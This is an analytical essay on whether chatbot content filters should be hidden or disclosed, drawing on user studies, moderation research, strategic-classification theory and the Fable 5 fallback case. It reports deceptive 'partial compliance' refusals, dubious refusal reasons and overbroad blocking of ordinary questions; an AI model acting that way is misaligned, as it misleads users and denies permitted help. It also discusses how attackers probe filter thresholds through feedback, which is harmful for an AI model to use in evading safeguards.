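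A company's logs cover only the middle two columns, so the company can't tell a user who has stopped asking altogether from one who asks a rival chatbot or a pharmacist. Researchers could recruit volunteers to share their activity on several services and keep a short weekly diary of questions they decided not to ask, and why. The diary would help separate people who have lost interest from people who are afraid, since their logs can be identical. Keeping a diary might also make people more conscious of being watched, so the researchers would need a comparison group that doesn't keep one.

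To find out whether knowing about a filter stops users from asking, a company could show a notice about an existing filter to a random group of users and count how many ask lawful questions near the filter's subject over the next month. A second group could get a notice that also explains the rule clearly, which would test the argument about vagueness. If 2% of users normally ask such a question in a month, and the notice cuts that to 1.8%, the formula used earlier for detecting weaker answers gives about 73,000 users per group. A large AI company could easily run a test of that size, but few outside researchers could.

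## Does hidden filtering cost trust, and does disclosure restore it?

Telling users about a filter may change what they ask and how much they rely on the answers. Few researchers have measured reliance directly. Most have measured related outcomes, such as satisfaction with a reply, perceived fairness or willingness to use the service again, and a filter can improve one of these while worsening another.

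### The refusal that people like best

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared how people react to different kinds of refusal. In the study, 480 people in the United States each used four simulated chatbots, one for each sensitive area: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants asked each chatbot two questions, one while playing someone with a harmless motive and one while playing someone with a malicious motive. For example, a participant who asked how to make fire without matches might play a camper or a criminal who wanted to destroy evidence.

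GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, and they were of five types. A direct refusal simply declined, an explained refusal gave a reason, and a redirection declined but suggested something related. Full compliance answered the question, while partial compliance sounded cooperative but was deliberately vague. Every participant saw four full-compliance replies and one of each other type, so 1,920 of the 3,840 ratings were for full compliance and 480 were for each other type.

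Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales right after reading it. The table shows how many points higher or lower each type of reply scored than a full answer.

| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
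| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance increased frustration 61% less than a direct refusal did, and it reduced satisfaction 59% less. The motive participants role-played had almost no effect on their ratings.

Participants rated partial compliance as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, although partial compliance was the only type that hid the refusal. They were rating how transparent the reply seemed about what it disclosed, so a reply could score well if they didn't notice what it left out. Participants did sense that something was missing. They rated partial compliance 1.34 points lower than a full answer for compliance with their request, but they rated a direct refusal 4.18 points lower.

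The questions also made vague answers easy to forgive. For example, a general reply is nearly a good answer to "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the participants didn't need the information. The woman with flu needs a number, so she might prefer a plain refusal that sends her to a pharmacist.

The study's most important limit on the question of trust is that participants gave their ratings before they learned how the replies were made. They saw a debriefing screen at the end, but Zheng and colleagues report no reactions to it. So people prefer a refusal they don't recognise as one, but the study can't show what they think once they find out. Zheng and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they recommend partial compliance as a way to build systems that users trust.

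In a study of nine language models, partial compliance was rarer than the other kinds of refusal. The study also found that reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. But companies may be moving towards it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes GPT-5 replies that imply some compliance but don't do what the user asked, and calls this an increasingly common strategy in newer models.

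### What happens when people find out

Some of the best evidence about discovery comes from East Germany in 1989, when large numbers of citizens were leaving the country and state news hid the scale of the crisis. Many East Germans could also watch West German television. In *Sometimes Less Is More*, Gläßel and Paula (2019) combined 17,551 approval ratings of East German state media from weekly surveys with daily records of West German news reports.

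Gläßel and Paula found that people strongly disapproved of the censored state news if they had access to West German reports that contradicted it. West German television reached only some parts of the country, and its coverage of the crisis changed from day to day, so Gläßel and Paula compared both regions and days. The regional comparison alone would have been weak evidence, because people within reach of Western television might have disliked the state media anyway. But a constant dislike can't explain why approval changed with the coverage.

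Approval of state media isn't the same as trust in a chatbot, and people have more at stake in a national crisis than in most chats. The finding applies best to chatbots when users can check an answer. Many can, since four in five American users of AI assistants have tried a second one. But a second chatbot is a worse check than West German television was, because two models often give different answers for reasons unrelated to filtering.

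### When the company denies it

A company suspected of hidden filtering can also deny it. In 2020, the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said "Shadowbanning is not a thing", but *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* presents evidence that it is. Such a denial can be true if the word is defined narrowly. According to The Conversation's *What is shadowbanning?*, platforms typically deny the practice by using the word's original meaning from 2001, which is narrower than today's. Users who hear the denial probably won't know that the company is using the older meaning.

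For *Shadowbanning is not a thing* (2021), Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied posts, blogs and videos about the shadowbanning dispute. Cotter calls the platform's behaviour "black box gaslighting". Because people assume that a platform understands its own algorithm, its denial can make users doubt what they have seen and worked out for themselves, and make their criticism less credible to others. *Platform gaslighting* (2025) extends the idea to vague replies from company staff and automated systems that play down users' experiences.

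These interviews show how a denial can damage trust, but not by how much. Denials can also be true, since users sometimes mistake a bug or an unpopular post for a shadowban, as earlier cases showed. Even when a platform is honest, users can't tell a true denial from a false one without a record of what happened to the post.

Since 2023, a page called Account Status in Instagram's settings has told users whether their posts break the rules for recommendation to people who don't follow them. *'Sexy jail' and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed 100 people who post pole dancing, a group that Instagram had apologised to in 2019 for wrongly hiding its hashtags. Most were glad to know that Instagram was restricting them. But the page also confirmed what they had suspected through years of denials, and one wrote that learning "we were just being gaslit" was worse than not knowing.

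Disclosure can lower trust at first because it also reveals the company's past behaviour. A company that has never denied its filter avoids this particular loss, but it can still lose trust for concealing the filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

### The block, the concealment or the denial?

Users might lose trust because a filter blocked them, because the company hid the filter, or because it denied having one. The evidence suggests a visible block mainly reduces satisfaction. Visitors to Chatbot Arena almost always preferred a normal answer to a refusal, but they were voting on single replies, not the service as a whole.

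Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how hidden filtering and disclosure affect trust in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They asked 599 people in the United States to rate an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The system gave some correct answers and some false ones, and it refused zero, two or four questions depending on the group. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 out of 5 on average. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

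At the end of the session, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including how trustworthy, reliable and competent it seemed. The average of these items did not differ significantly between the five groups. People who most disliked uncertainty rated the refusing systems lower, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. For everyone else, a few annoying refusals did little to lower the ratings. However, the session lasted only about 17 minutes, participants hadn't chosen the questions, and the system refused because it was unsure of the answer. A refusal that implies the user is dangerous might well lower ratings more.

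Concealment causes a different problem, because the user can't tell which answers to doubt. Suppose that a researcher gets 1,000 answers from a service and that a filter has weakened 20 of them. If each weakened answer carries a notice, the researcher has 20 answers to check. If the researcher knows only that the filter exists, every answer has a 2% chance of being weakened, and finding all 20 could mean checking all 1,000. At five minutes per check, that is

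1,000 × 5 minutes ≈ 83 hours, instead of 20 × 5 minutes = 100 minutes.

Even imperfect notices can help. If 20 of 1,000 answers are weakened and 18 of those carry notices, only 2 of the 982 answers without notices are weakened, or about 0.2%. Many researchers would accept that risk, but only if they believe the notices. If the company has already denied a filter that turned out to be real, an answer without a notice is less reassuring. The loss of trust after such a denial is partly a sensible response to new information and partly hurt feelings.

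This reasoning fits the reaction to Fable 5, whose hidden filter drew harsher criticism than its visible ones. It also fits the East German results, although the censorship, falsehoods and political crisis occurred together there, so we can't tell which of them people were reacting against.

An experiment could separate the effects of the block, the concealment and the denial. One group of users would get full answers, and three other groups would get the same weakened answers. The service would tell one of these three groups about the filter each time, tell another only at the end, and falsely deny the filter to the last before telling them. Researchers would then measure how much each group relied on later answers. Comparing full answers with notified ones would show the effect of the block, and comparing immediate with late notice would show the effect of concealment. Any further loss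 of reliance in the group that was lied to would show the effect of the denial. Even a few questions after the debriefing in the study by Zheng and colleagues would have been a good start.

### Publishing the rules

A company that discloses its filtering can publish its rules, notify users each time the filter acts, give a reason, and let them appeal, or do only some of these.

Publishing the rules is the most common step, but many companies do it badly. The researchers who studied Reddit complaints about AI filters also read the public policies of 14 generative AI tools. The University of Chicago reports that most tools listed what they prohibited, but the guidance was often scattered across terms of service, help pages and FAQs.

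Knowing the rules may make a block seem fairer. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Those who had read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. But people who read guidelines may already be more accepting of rules, so reading the guidelines may not explain all of the difference.

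*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health, and interviewed 16 of them. Both groups wanted early and substantial disclosure of what a chatbot could offer, so that users would not build up expectations that a refusal then disappointed. The study is good evidence of what users want, but it didn't test whether early disclosure makes a later refusal less painful.

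### Notifying users each time

When moderators remove a post, Reddit doesn't automatically tell the user who wrote it, who can still see it on their own profile. Many users can find out only by checking the community's page for the post. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, 37% of participants didn't understand why their post was removed, and 29% expressed some frustration. Silent removals led people to invent explanations, which made their attitudes more negative.

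A bare notice does not necessarily restore trust. In Are's survey, 65% of participants said that Instagram's notices had not improved their experience, 25% said that they might have, and 10% said that they had. Participants complained that the reasons were vague and that they had to look for the notices in the app's settings. Participants came through Are's personal Instagram account and a clothing brand that Are represents, and Are describes the research as academic activism. People with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for Instagram users in general, and the complaints about how the notices work are more informative than the exact figures.

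A notice is useful to an AI user even if it is unwelcome. With one, the woman with flu knows that the number was left out on purpose, so she can stop rewording her question and look at the leaflet.

### Giving a reason

Researchers have tested giving users a reason for a removal far more than any other kind of disclosure. In the survey of 907 Reddit users, people who had received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to say they would post again. These answers reflect attitudes and don't show what people did afterwards.

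*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used 32 million Reddit posts to link explanations for removals to users' later posts and removals. According to the summary in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), explanations made users less likely to break the rules again. However, moderators choose when to explain, and they may do so more often for people who seem to have made an honest mistake. Explanations can also influence other people who see them, according to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), but that can't happen in a private chat.

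Fewer removals might also mean that users have learned how to avoid detection. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, raise this problem but don't fully solve it. They studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, in which a moderator had publicly explained a removal to a named user. For each user, they estimated the probability of self-censorship, meaning a steep fall in posting, and of resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. They then calculated

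P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance)).

A user with a 20% chance of self-censoring and a 10% chance of resisting would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% for compliance. But someone who keeps posting forbidden material and never gets caught would also score highly.

Explanations from bots were followed by more compliance and less self-censorship than those from human moderators' personal accounts or from accounts shared by a moderation team. Self-censorship was highest after explanations from shared accounts. Bots may have handled simpler cases, so this doesn't prove that people prefer explanations from a machine. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. Every user in this study received an explanation, so it can't show whether explaining is better than giving no explanation.

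Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured reactions to a single reply. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues compared ways for a chatbot to decline a request. According to a summary by Nahar and colleagues, people found brief denials without a justification more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. In ratings collected by Zheng and colleagues, explained refusals also scored higher than direct ones, by 0.77 points on satisfaction and 1.53 points on transparency.

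Nahar and colleagues tested whether this benefit lasts when refusals become common. When the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused 4, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been due to chance. Reasons made no significant difference to how people rated the system as a whole, including its trustworthiness. A company probably can't make up for an oversensitive filter by explaining its refusals.

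In this experiment, the researchers assigned each question a reason, either that the system had found too little information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants were happier with a reason even though it described nothing the system had done. Real chatbots can also give poor reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that some of the reasons models gave for not repeating Wikipedia text were dubious, and treats them as language the models have learned to use when they refuse. Such a reason may please users until they check it, and could then do the same damage as a false denial.

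### Offering an appeal

Of these steps, only an appeal can correct a mistake for the user it affected, but appeals also have the least evidence behind them. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Molina and Sundar in which users felt more in control when they could give feedback to a moderation system. That supports giving users a say, but feedback doesn't necessarily reverse a decision.

Instagram's appeals show how a badly run system can add to the frustration. In Are's survey, 72% of participants said the ability to appeal had not improved their experience, 22% said maybe it had and 6% said it had. One had waited less than a day for some decisions and more than two weeks for others. Others found no record of their appeal, or won an appeal and then saw Instagram flag the same video again. These are failures of Instagram's process, so the survey can't show how users would respond to quick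 appeals with lasting results.

Few of the 14 AI tools explained how to appeal a decision. An appeal that takes two weeks could still help a programmer who has lost access to a model, but it would not help the woman with flu, who needs an answer before her next tablet. A button to report the mistake and a link to reliable advice would help her more.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already requires social media platforms and other hosting services to send users a statement of reasons when they restrict users' content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts and the rule behind it, any use of automated tools, and how to contest the decision. The duty covers posts that a platform makes less visible as well as those it removes, so it applies to much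 of what users call shadowbanning.

In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court enforced this duty against X, formerly Twitter. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, harder to find in searches. The court ruled that X had not given him the clear and specific reasons that Article 17 requires.

Whether chatbots have the same duty is unsettled. Stanusch and colleagues explain that the Act defines content moderation in terms of information "provided by recipients of the service", meaning its users. A chatbot writes its own answers, so weakening one doesn't clearly fit that definition. A lawyer could argue that the user provides the prompt and that blocking it is a restriction, but Article 17 was written for services that store and share what users post.

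Some chatbots are part of services that the Digital Services Act does cover, such as Copilot in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The EU has designated Bing as a very large search engine, so Microsoft must assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections. That is different from telling a particular user why a question about an election got no answer. Stanusch and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act, which does cover chatbots, doesn't address content moderation. So someone who posts a chatbot's answer on X has a right to know why if X hides the post, but may have no right to know why the chatbot left out half of the answer without saying so.

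## Does secrecy make a filter more effective?

A law that made chatbots report every weakened answer would be a mistake if the reports helped attackers more than honest users. Anthropic reasoned much like this when it explained why it had first hidden the Fable 5 safeguard. Set out in full, the argument for secrecy has four steps:

1. Attackers learn from feedback. Someone who can see which requests a filter blocks can improve the next one.
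2. A silent filter gives them no feedback.
3. Without feedback, they need longer to get past it.
4. The delay is worth what the secrecy costs everyone else.

Visible filters have drawbacks too. Fable 5's were so broad that asking "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon got a normal answer. If a hidden filter could have let that question through, ordinary users would have gained something from the secrecy.

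Companies that fight spam and fraud have relied on secrecy for much longer than AI companies have. An email service doesn't tell spammers which of their messages went to the junk folder, and a bank doesn't publish the score at which it stops a card payment. But spammers can open an account with the email service and send themselves test messages to see which ones are filtered, and a thief knows at once when a payment fails.

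### What silence keeps from an attacker

Feedback clearly helps attackers. In the simple model described earlier, finding a threshold takes seven attempts when blocks are visible and hundreds when they are silent. Research on software flaws also suggests that information speeds up attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed with attacks on flaws that were disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks came sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was the same.

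Attackers may still get feedback when a filter is silent, because they can test the answer. Someone who asks for code to break into a computer can run it and see whether it works. If it fails, they don't need to know whether a filter or a weak model was to blame. But someone who asks for help with a biological weapon would need a laboratory and a lot of time to discover that the answer was wrong. Silent filters therefore withhold the most feedback in subjects where answers are slow or dangerous to check.

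Anthropic used it in nearly the opposite case. Teams that build AI models constantly measure the speed and results of their training runs, so they are better able than almost anyone to notice when a suggestion doesn't help.

Secrets also get out. Anthropic itself revealed the Fable safeguard in the system card. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project that tried to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, from data donated by the public.

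Secrecy slows attackers down for less time when they can easily try again. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) argued that secrecy works best against a first attack. He used this to explain why soldiers believe that "loose lips sink ships" while computer security experts distrust "security through obscurity". A hidden trap can stop the first soldiers who walk into it, but hackers can probe a firewall repeatedly and learn from each attempt. A chatbot is more like the firewall, since it is easy to send another message.

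The value of a delay also depends on how the defender uses it. When only a few people know about a software flaw, its maker can fix it before most attackers hear of it. A company that hides a filter gets a similar benefit only if it uses the time to build a better one. Meanwhile, users report fewer of the hidden filter's mistakes.

These gains have to be weighed against the cost to harmless users. Suppose that, in a million messages, a hidden filter wrongly weakens 10 answers, while a visible filter with a wider margin wrongly blocks 100. A user who sees a block loses 5 minutes finding the answer elsewhere. A user who trusts a weakened answer loses 2 hours before the problem comes to light. The total losses are

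visible: 100 × 5 = 500 minutes; hidden: 10 × 120 = 1,200 minutes.

The hidden filter makes a tenth as many mistakes as the visible one but wastes more than twice as much time in total. Each of its mistakes wastes 24 times as much time (120 ÷ 5), so it would have to make 1/24 as many mistakes to break even. So even if a hidden filter could be narrower, as Anthropic claims, that alone doesn't show that harmless users were better off.

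Preventing a single mass-casualty attack would be worth far more than 1,200 minutes. The argument for secrecy is strongest when the possible harm is extreme, attackers can't easily check the answers they get, and the company is using the delay to build a better safeguard. Few filtered subjects meet all three conditions.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an article on military codes that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which the users can change, should need to be secret. Security engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle.

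*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to classifiers that attackers try to fool. It advises anyone testing a defence to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. A defence can still depend on a small secret if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

A cipher's key meets both conditions. A 128-bit key, a common length, has 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess doesn't reveal whether it was close. If the key leaks, its owner can generate a new one instantly.

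A filter's threshold is comparatively hard to keep secret. An attacker learns from every visible block which side of the threshold the request was on, so a few attempts can be enough to find it. The company also can't choose a new boundary at random, because the boundary has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. A retrained filter will probably block many of the same requests as the old one, so attackers can reuse much of what they learned.

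Researchers have tried to give classifiers something closer to a real key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposed, for example, that each self-driving car could have a recognition system built around its own secret key. This makes training more complex, and the paper acknowledges that keeping the key secret may not be easy. The idea seems less useful for a chatbot, because a well-disguised dangerous request might look harmless to the filter whatever key it used.

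*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reviewed the classic design principles of computer security and also concluded that keeping a design secret adds little protection. But designers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing everything. Someone with a complete copy of a classifier could try millions of wordings on their own computer without anyone noticing. Without a copy, they have to send each attempt to the company, which can watch for patterns and close the account. This is a good reason to keep the classifier private, but not to hide from users that the filter exists, what subjects it covers or when it has blocked them.

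### When honest people adapt too

Honest people and attackers both adapt to rules they know about, but the argument for secrecy only accounts for attackers. The woman with flu might explain why she is asking about her tablets if she knew that the explanation would help. Researchers in strategic classification study what happens when people change the information a classifier uses to judge them in order to get a better result.

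The standard version, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a game with two moves. A bank, say, first announces a rule for approving loans. Each applicant then decides whether to change their details, for instance by opening another credit card. An applicant with details x picks the new details u that maximise

f(u) − c(x, u),

where f(u) is 1 if the bank approves the loan and −1 if it refuses, and c(x, u) is the cost of the change. Going from refusal to approval is worth 2, so applicants make the change if it costs less than 2. A bank that expects this can set its threshold higher to compensate.

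Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens if the bank hides its rule. Applicants then have to estimate the rule from earlier decisions, such as those on their friends' loans, and they adapt to their estimate. The bank still chooses its rule as if applicants knew it. The researchers define

price of opacity = the bank's error rate with the rule hidden − its error rate with the rule open.

If the price is positive, the bank makes more mistakes by keeping the secret.

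For example, suppose a hundred people apply for a loan, one with each true score from 0 to 99. Those with a true score of 50 or more will repay. Anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points without becoming more likely to repay. The bank knows this, so it sets the threshold at 60. If the bank publishes the threshold, the applicants from 50 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and get their loans. Nobody below 50 can reach 60, so the bank makes no mistakes.

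Now the bank hides the threshold, and applicants guess that it is 57. Those with scores from 50 to 56 raise them to 57, and those from 57 to 59 leave theirs unchanged because they think they already qualify. The bank turns down all ten, although they would have repaid. The guess was off by only 3 points, and the real and guessed rules disagree about only three scores, but the error rate has risen from 0% to 10%, so the price of opacity is 10 percentage points.

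The result changes if the bank doesn't account for gaming and sets the threshold at 50. The table shows the number of mistakes in each case.

| The bank's threshold | Rule open | Hidden, and applicants guess 3 points too low | Hidden, and applicants guess 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, allowing for gaming | 0 | 10 good applicants refused | 3 good applicants refused |
| 50, ignoring gaming | 10 bad applicants approved | 0 | 7 bad applicants approved |

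In this example, secrecy hurts the bank that prepared for gaming and helps the one that didn't. This could be why secrecy appeals to companies that have to release a product before its filter is ready.

Ghalme and colleagues also proved that secrecy raises the error rate whenever the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the open rule's error rate. Suppose the open rule gets 3% of cases wrong and secrecy changes the outcome in 10%. At most 3% can be corrections of old mistakes, so at least 7% are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 4 percentage points.

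They then tested the idea on 20,222 real loan requests from the lending website Prosper, with simulated applicants who learned the bank's rule from examples. When applicants had seen only a few examples, hiding the rule lowered the bank's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the drop was still about 4 points. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but most of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was refused.

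*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits this work as the first to show that the "price of opacity" can be positive, meaning that hiding a rule can increase errors. But Ghalme and colleagues found a simulated population in which hiding the rule consistently reduced the bank's errors.

Their proof also shows that, in this model, secrecy changes outcomes only by turning down people the open rule would have approved, so it never lets in anyone the open rule would have kept out. The bank loses only by refusing good customers. A company that filters help with biological weapons might accept that kind of mistake, because it considers one missed attacker far worse than thousands of blocked students. The price of opacity gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so a positive price is a strong argument against secrecy in lending but a weaker argument against it in filters for the most dangerous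 subjects.

### How long the advantage lasts

Attackers can talk to each other, which the loan model leaves out. Geary and Gouk (*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, 2025) simulated applicants who pooled reports of the decisions they received, with 5% of the reports wrong. On credit card fraud data, a hidden fixed rule did well at first, but within 100 reports applicants had learned enough about it to eliminate the advantage.

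Those applicants started with a list of possible rules and only had to work out which one was in use. Real attackers have no such list, so they would probably need many more than 100 reports. In both cases, though, the advantage of secrecy fades because each decision reveals a little more about a fixed rule.

Geary and Gouk suggest an open alternative. The operator announces two rules and picks one at random for each decision, so that even someone who knows both can't tell which to prepare for. This beat the best single open rule by up to 8 to 15 percentage points on three datasets, and pooling reports didn't remove the advantage. It would work much less well for a chatbot. A loan applicant gets one decision, but a chatbot user can ask again. If a random choice lets a request through half of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

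1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), an operator does better by being open about its random choices when people adapt to get a better result for themselves, but by hiding them when an adversary wants the classifier to fail. An AI company faces both kinds of people, so neither result settles whether it should disclose those choices.

Secrecy can also confuse the operator. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied an operator who keeps revising a rule while people see only its past versions. People respond to an average of the old rules, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. Compared with an open rule, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of

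1 ÷ (1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9, so that people remember old rules for a long time, the factor is 10. The operator is trying to learn from people who are still reacting to rules it has dropped. These are worst cases, and an operator who already had the perfect rule and kept it would make no mistakes. But AI companies often revise their filters, and users act on outdated theories about them.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) makes the best theoretical case for partial secrecy. In its model, the operator announces several possible rules and truthfully says that one of them is real. An employer, for instance, might announce that a job interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both can do well on either test, but those who planned to cram for only one now have to prepare for both.

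In one simulation, a single open rule classified 88.4% of people correctly. Adding one decoy rule raised this to 94.5%, and adding two raised it to 99.2%. More ambiguity wasn't always better, though. In another simulation, the effort required of qualified people first fell and then rose as the number of possible rules grew. Hiding only the threshold had a more limited effect, equivalent to making the rule harder to game.

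These results depend on people being so cautious that they change their details only if the change will succeed under every possible rule. That reasonably describes someone preparing for an exam they can take only once, but an attacker who can send another message in ten seconds has no reason to be so careful.

### Experiments and benchmarks

Researchers who use AI models in their work can also pay for a company's secrecy, even if they never try to get past a filter. Suppose a team measures how well a model performs on two kinds of programming task, and its true success rate is 80% on both. A hidden filter recognises a fifth of the second kind and lowers the success rate on those to 60%. The team will measure

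0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%.

Collecting more data would make the false conclusion more convincing, because the 4-point gap would look like chance in a small sample but like a solid finding across several thousand tasks. The team might then publish it as a fact about the model. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he couldn't trust the best model in the world with his own work on building models, and an error like this is a good reason for that distrust.

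Even visible filters complicate measurement. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent organisations' tests of Fable 5. Testers using Claude Code had to search a separate log of switches to Opus 4.8 to find out which model had answered. Those using the programming interface got refusals and could decide whether to send the prompts to Opus.

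Testers differed in how they scored the tasks that Opus answered in place of Fable. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Opus had answered about 8% of the tasks and included those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published scores both ways, once with the Opus answers and once with each refusal counted as a failure. Fable's score on the overall Vals index hardly changed, at 75.14% with the Opus answers and 74.92% without them. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

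The difference of 37.62 points must consist of questions that Fable's filter blocked and Opus got right. As a share of the correct answers, that is

37.62 ÷ 93.18 ≈ 40%.

Opus supplied about two in five of the correct answers in Fable's seemingly excellent score. Both scores are accurate, but neither measures what the underlying model knows about science. The higher one describes what a customer would get with fallback turned on, and the lower one describes what they would get without it.

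On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable running in Claude Code passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus took over. The tasks that triggered the filter may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure exactly how much the switch lowered the pass rate. Fable's combined rate of 22.0% was below GPT-5.5's 24.0%, although the two were much closer on the tasks Fable handled alone.

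The testers could publish separate scores only because they could see each switch. If Anthropic had covertly weakened the same answers, the testers would have had one score, and nobody outside the company could have distinguished the model's performance from the filter's effect. The scores also go out of date when a company adjusts a filter. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, which probably changed Fable's results on science questions even if the model stayed the same.

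### Showing the block but not the threshold

Companies can disclose some details of a filter and keep others secret. Most commonly, they tell users that a block occurred and what subject it concerned, but not where the threshold is. OpenAI's error codes for developers and Anthropic's fallback notices both do this.

Telling users that a filter has acted, while keeping its threshold secret, protects harmless users from false confidence in a weakened answer. It also lets attackers see whether each attempt triggered the filter, so on its own it does little to stop someone determined to find the threshold. Hikri and Rosenfeld's model suggests that hiding the threshold still has some value because it makes the filter harder to game.

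A visible filter can also be narrowed after launch, as Anthropic did when it retrained its biology classifier. That weakens the case for hiding a filter so that it can be narrow. Fallbacks fell after the retraining, but this doesn't show whether more harmful requests now get through.

### Making attempts expensive

*Security by Obscurity*, a Princeton CITP blog post about Swire's article, points out that secrecy makes more sense when probing is costly. A company can make probing more expensive by charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does for some of them.

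The charge is small for most people. At launch, Fable cost $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of a word). If Anthropic charges the ordinary input price for blocked requests, one of 1,000 tokens costs 1 cent, and the seven attempts in the simple search cost at most 7 cents. An automated attack with a million such requests would cost up to $10,000, so the charge could discourage mass probing but not a patient individual. People who send long documents would pay the most per request. A harmless request with 200,000 tokens of attached code would cost $2 each time the filter blocked it.

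Anthropic doesn't charge when its cybersecurity filter blocks a request before any output, so attackers can probe that filter without paying for those blocks.

### Checking people instead of requests

A criminal can send exactly the same request as a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems. A classifier that reads only the request cannot tell them apart, however good it is, but information about the sender might distinguish them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber therefore gives approved people and organisations access to more capable models. Approval for its first level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service, workspace, model and product, and a higher level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work covers the Opus models but not Fable.

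Verified access helps most with the false positives that annoy professionals, and it lets a company keep a strict filter for everyone else. It doesn't help students, hobbyists or people who can't prove what they do. A criminal could also steal a verified account, which would be more useful than an ordinary one. The Codex subscriber's complaint about being rerouted again after verification suggests that the process hasn't always worked smoothly, though this is only one report.

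### Penalising accounts

A company can also let attackers see each block but restrict their accounts after too many blocks. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a customer's access to a model when suspicious activity passes its thresholds, and it tells customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

Whether this is fair depends on how many flags trigger a penalty. A programmer who sends 200 harmless messages a day, or 6,000 a month, can expect three false flags a month if the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic once measured for its Sonnet 4.5 system. If false flags occur independently, the programmer would be penalized in about 58% of months if the penalty came after three flags, and in about 0.1% of months if it came after ten. An attacker whose requests the filter nearly always catches would still reach ten flags after about ten attempts.

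But some users get more false flags than others. A filter will score a toxicologist's ordinary work as much more dangerous than most people's. If it wrongly flags 5% of the 6,000 messages a toxicologist sends in a month, that makes 300 false flags, and any threshold low enough to stop an attacker would also penalize the toxicologist. Account penalties therefore need to be paired with verified access, or they will punish the professionals who have the best reasons to ask.

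Penalties also deter attackers only if accounts are hard to replace. In the seven-attempt search, the filter blocks about half of the attempts, so someone who loses an account after three blocks would need just one more account to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their charges, verification and penalties on their help pages but give no figures there on how many attackers these measures stop, so outsiders can't yet tell which works best.
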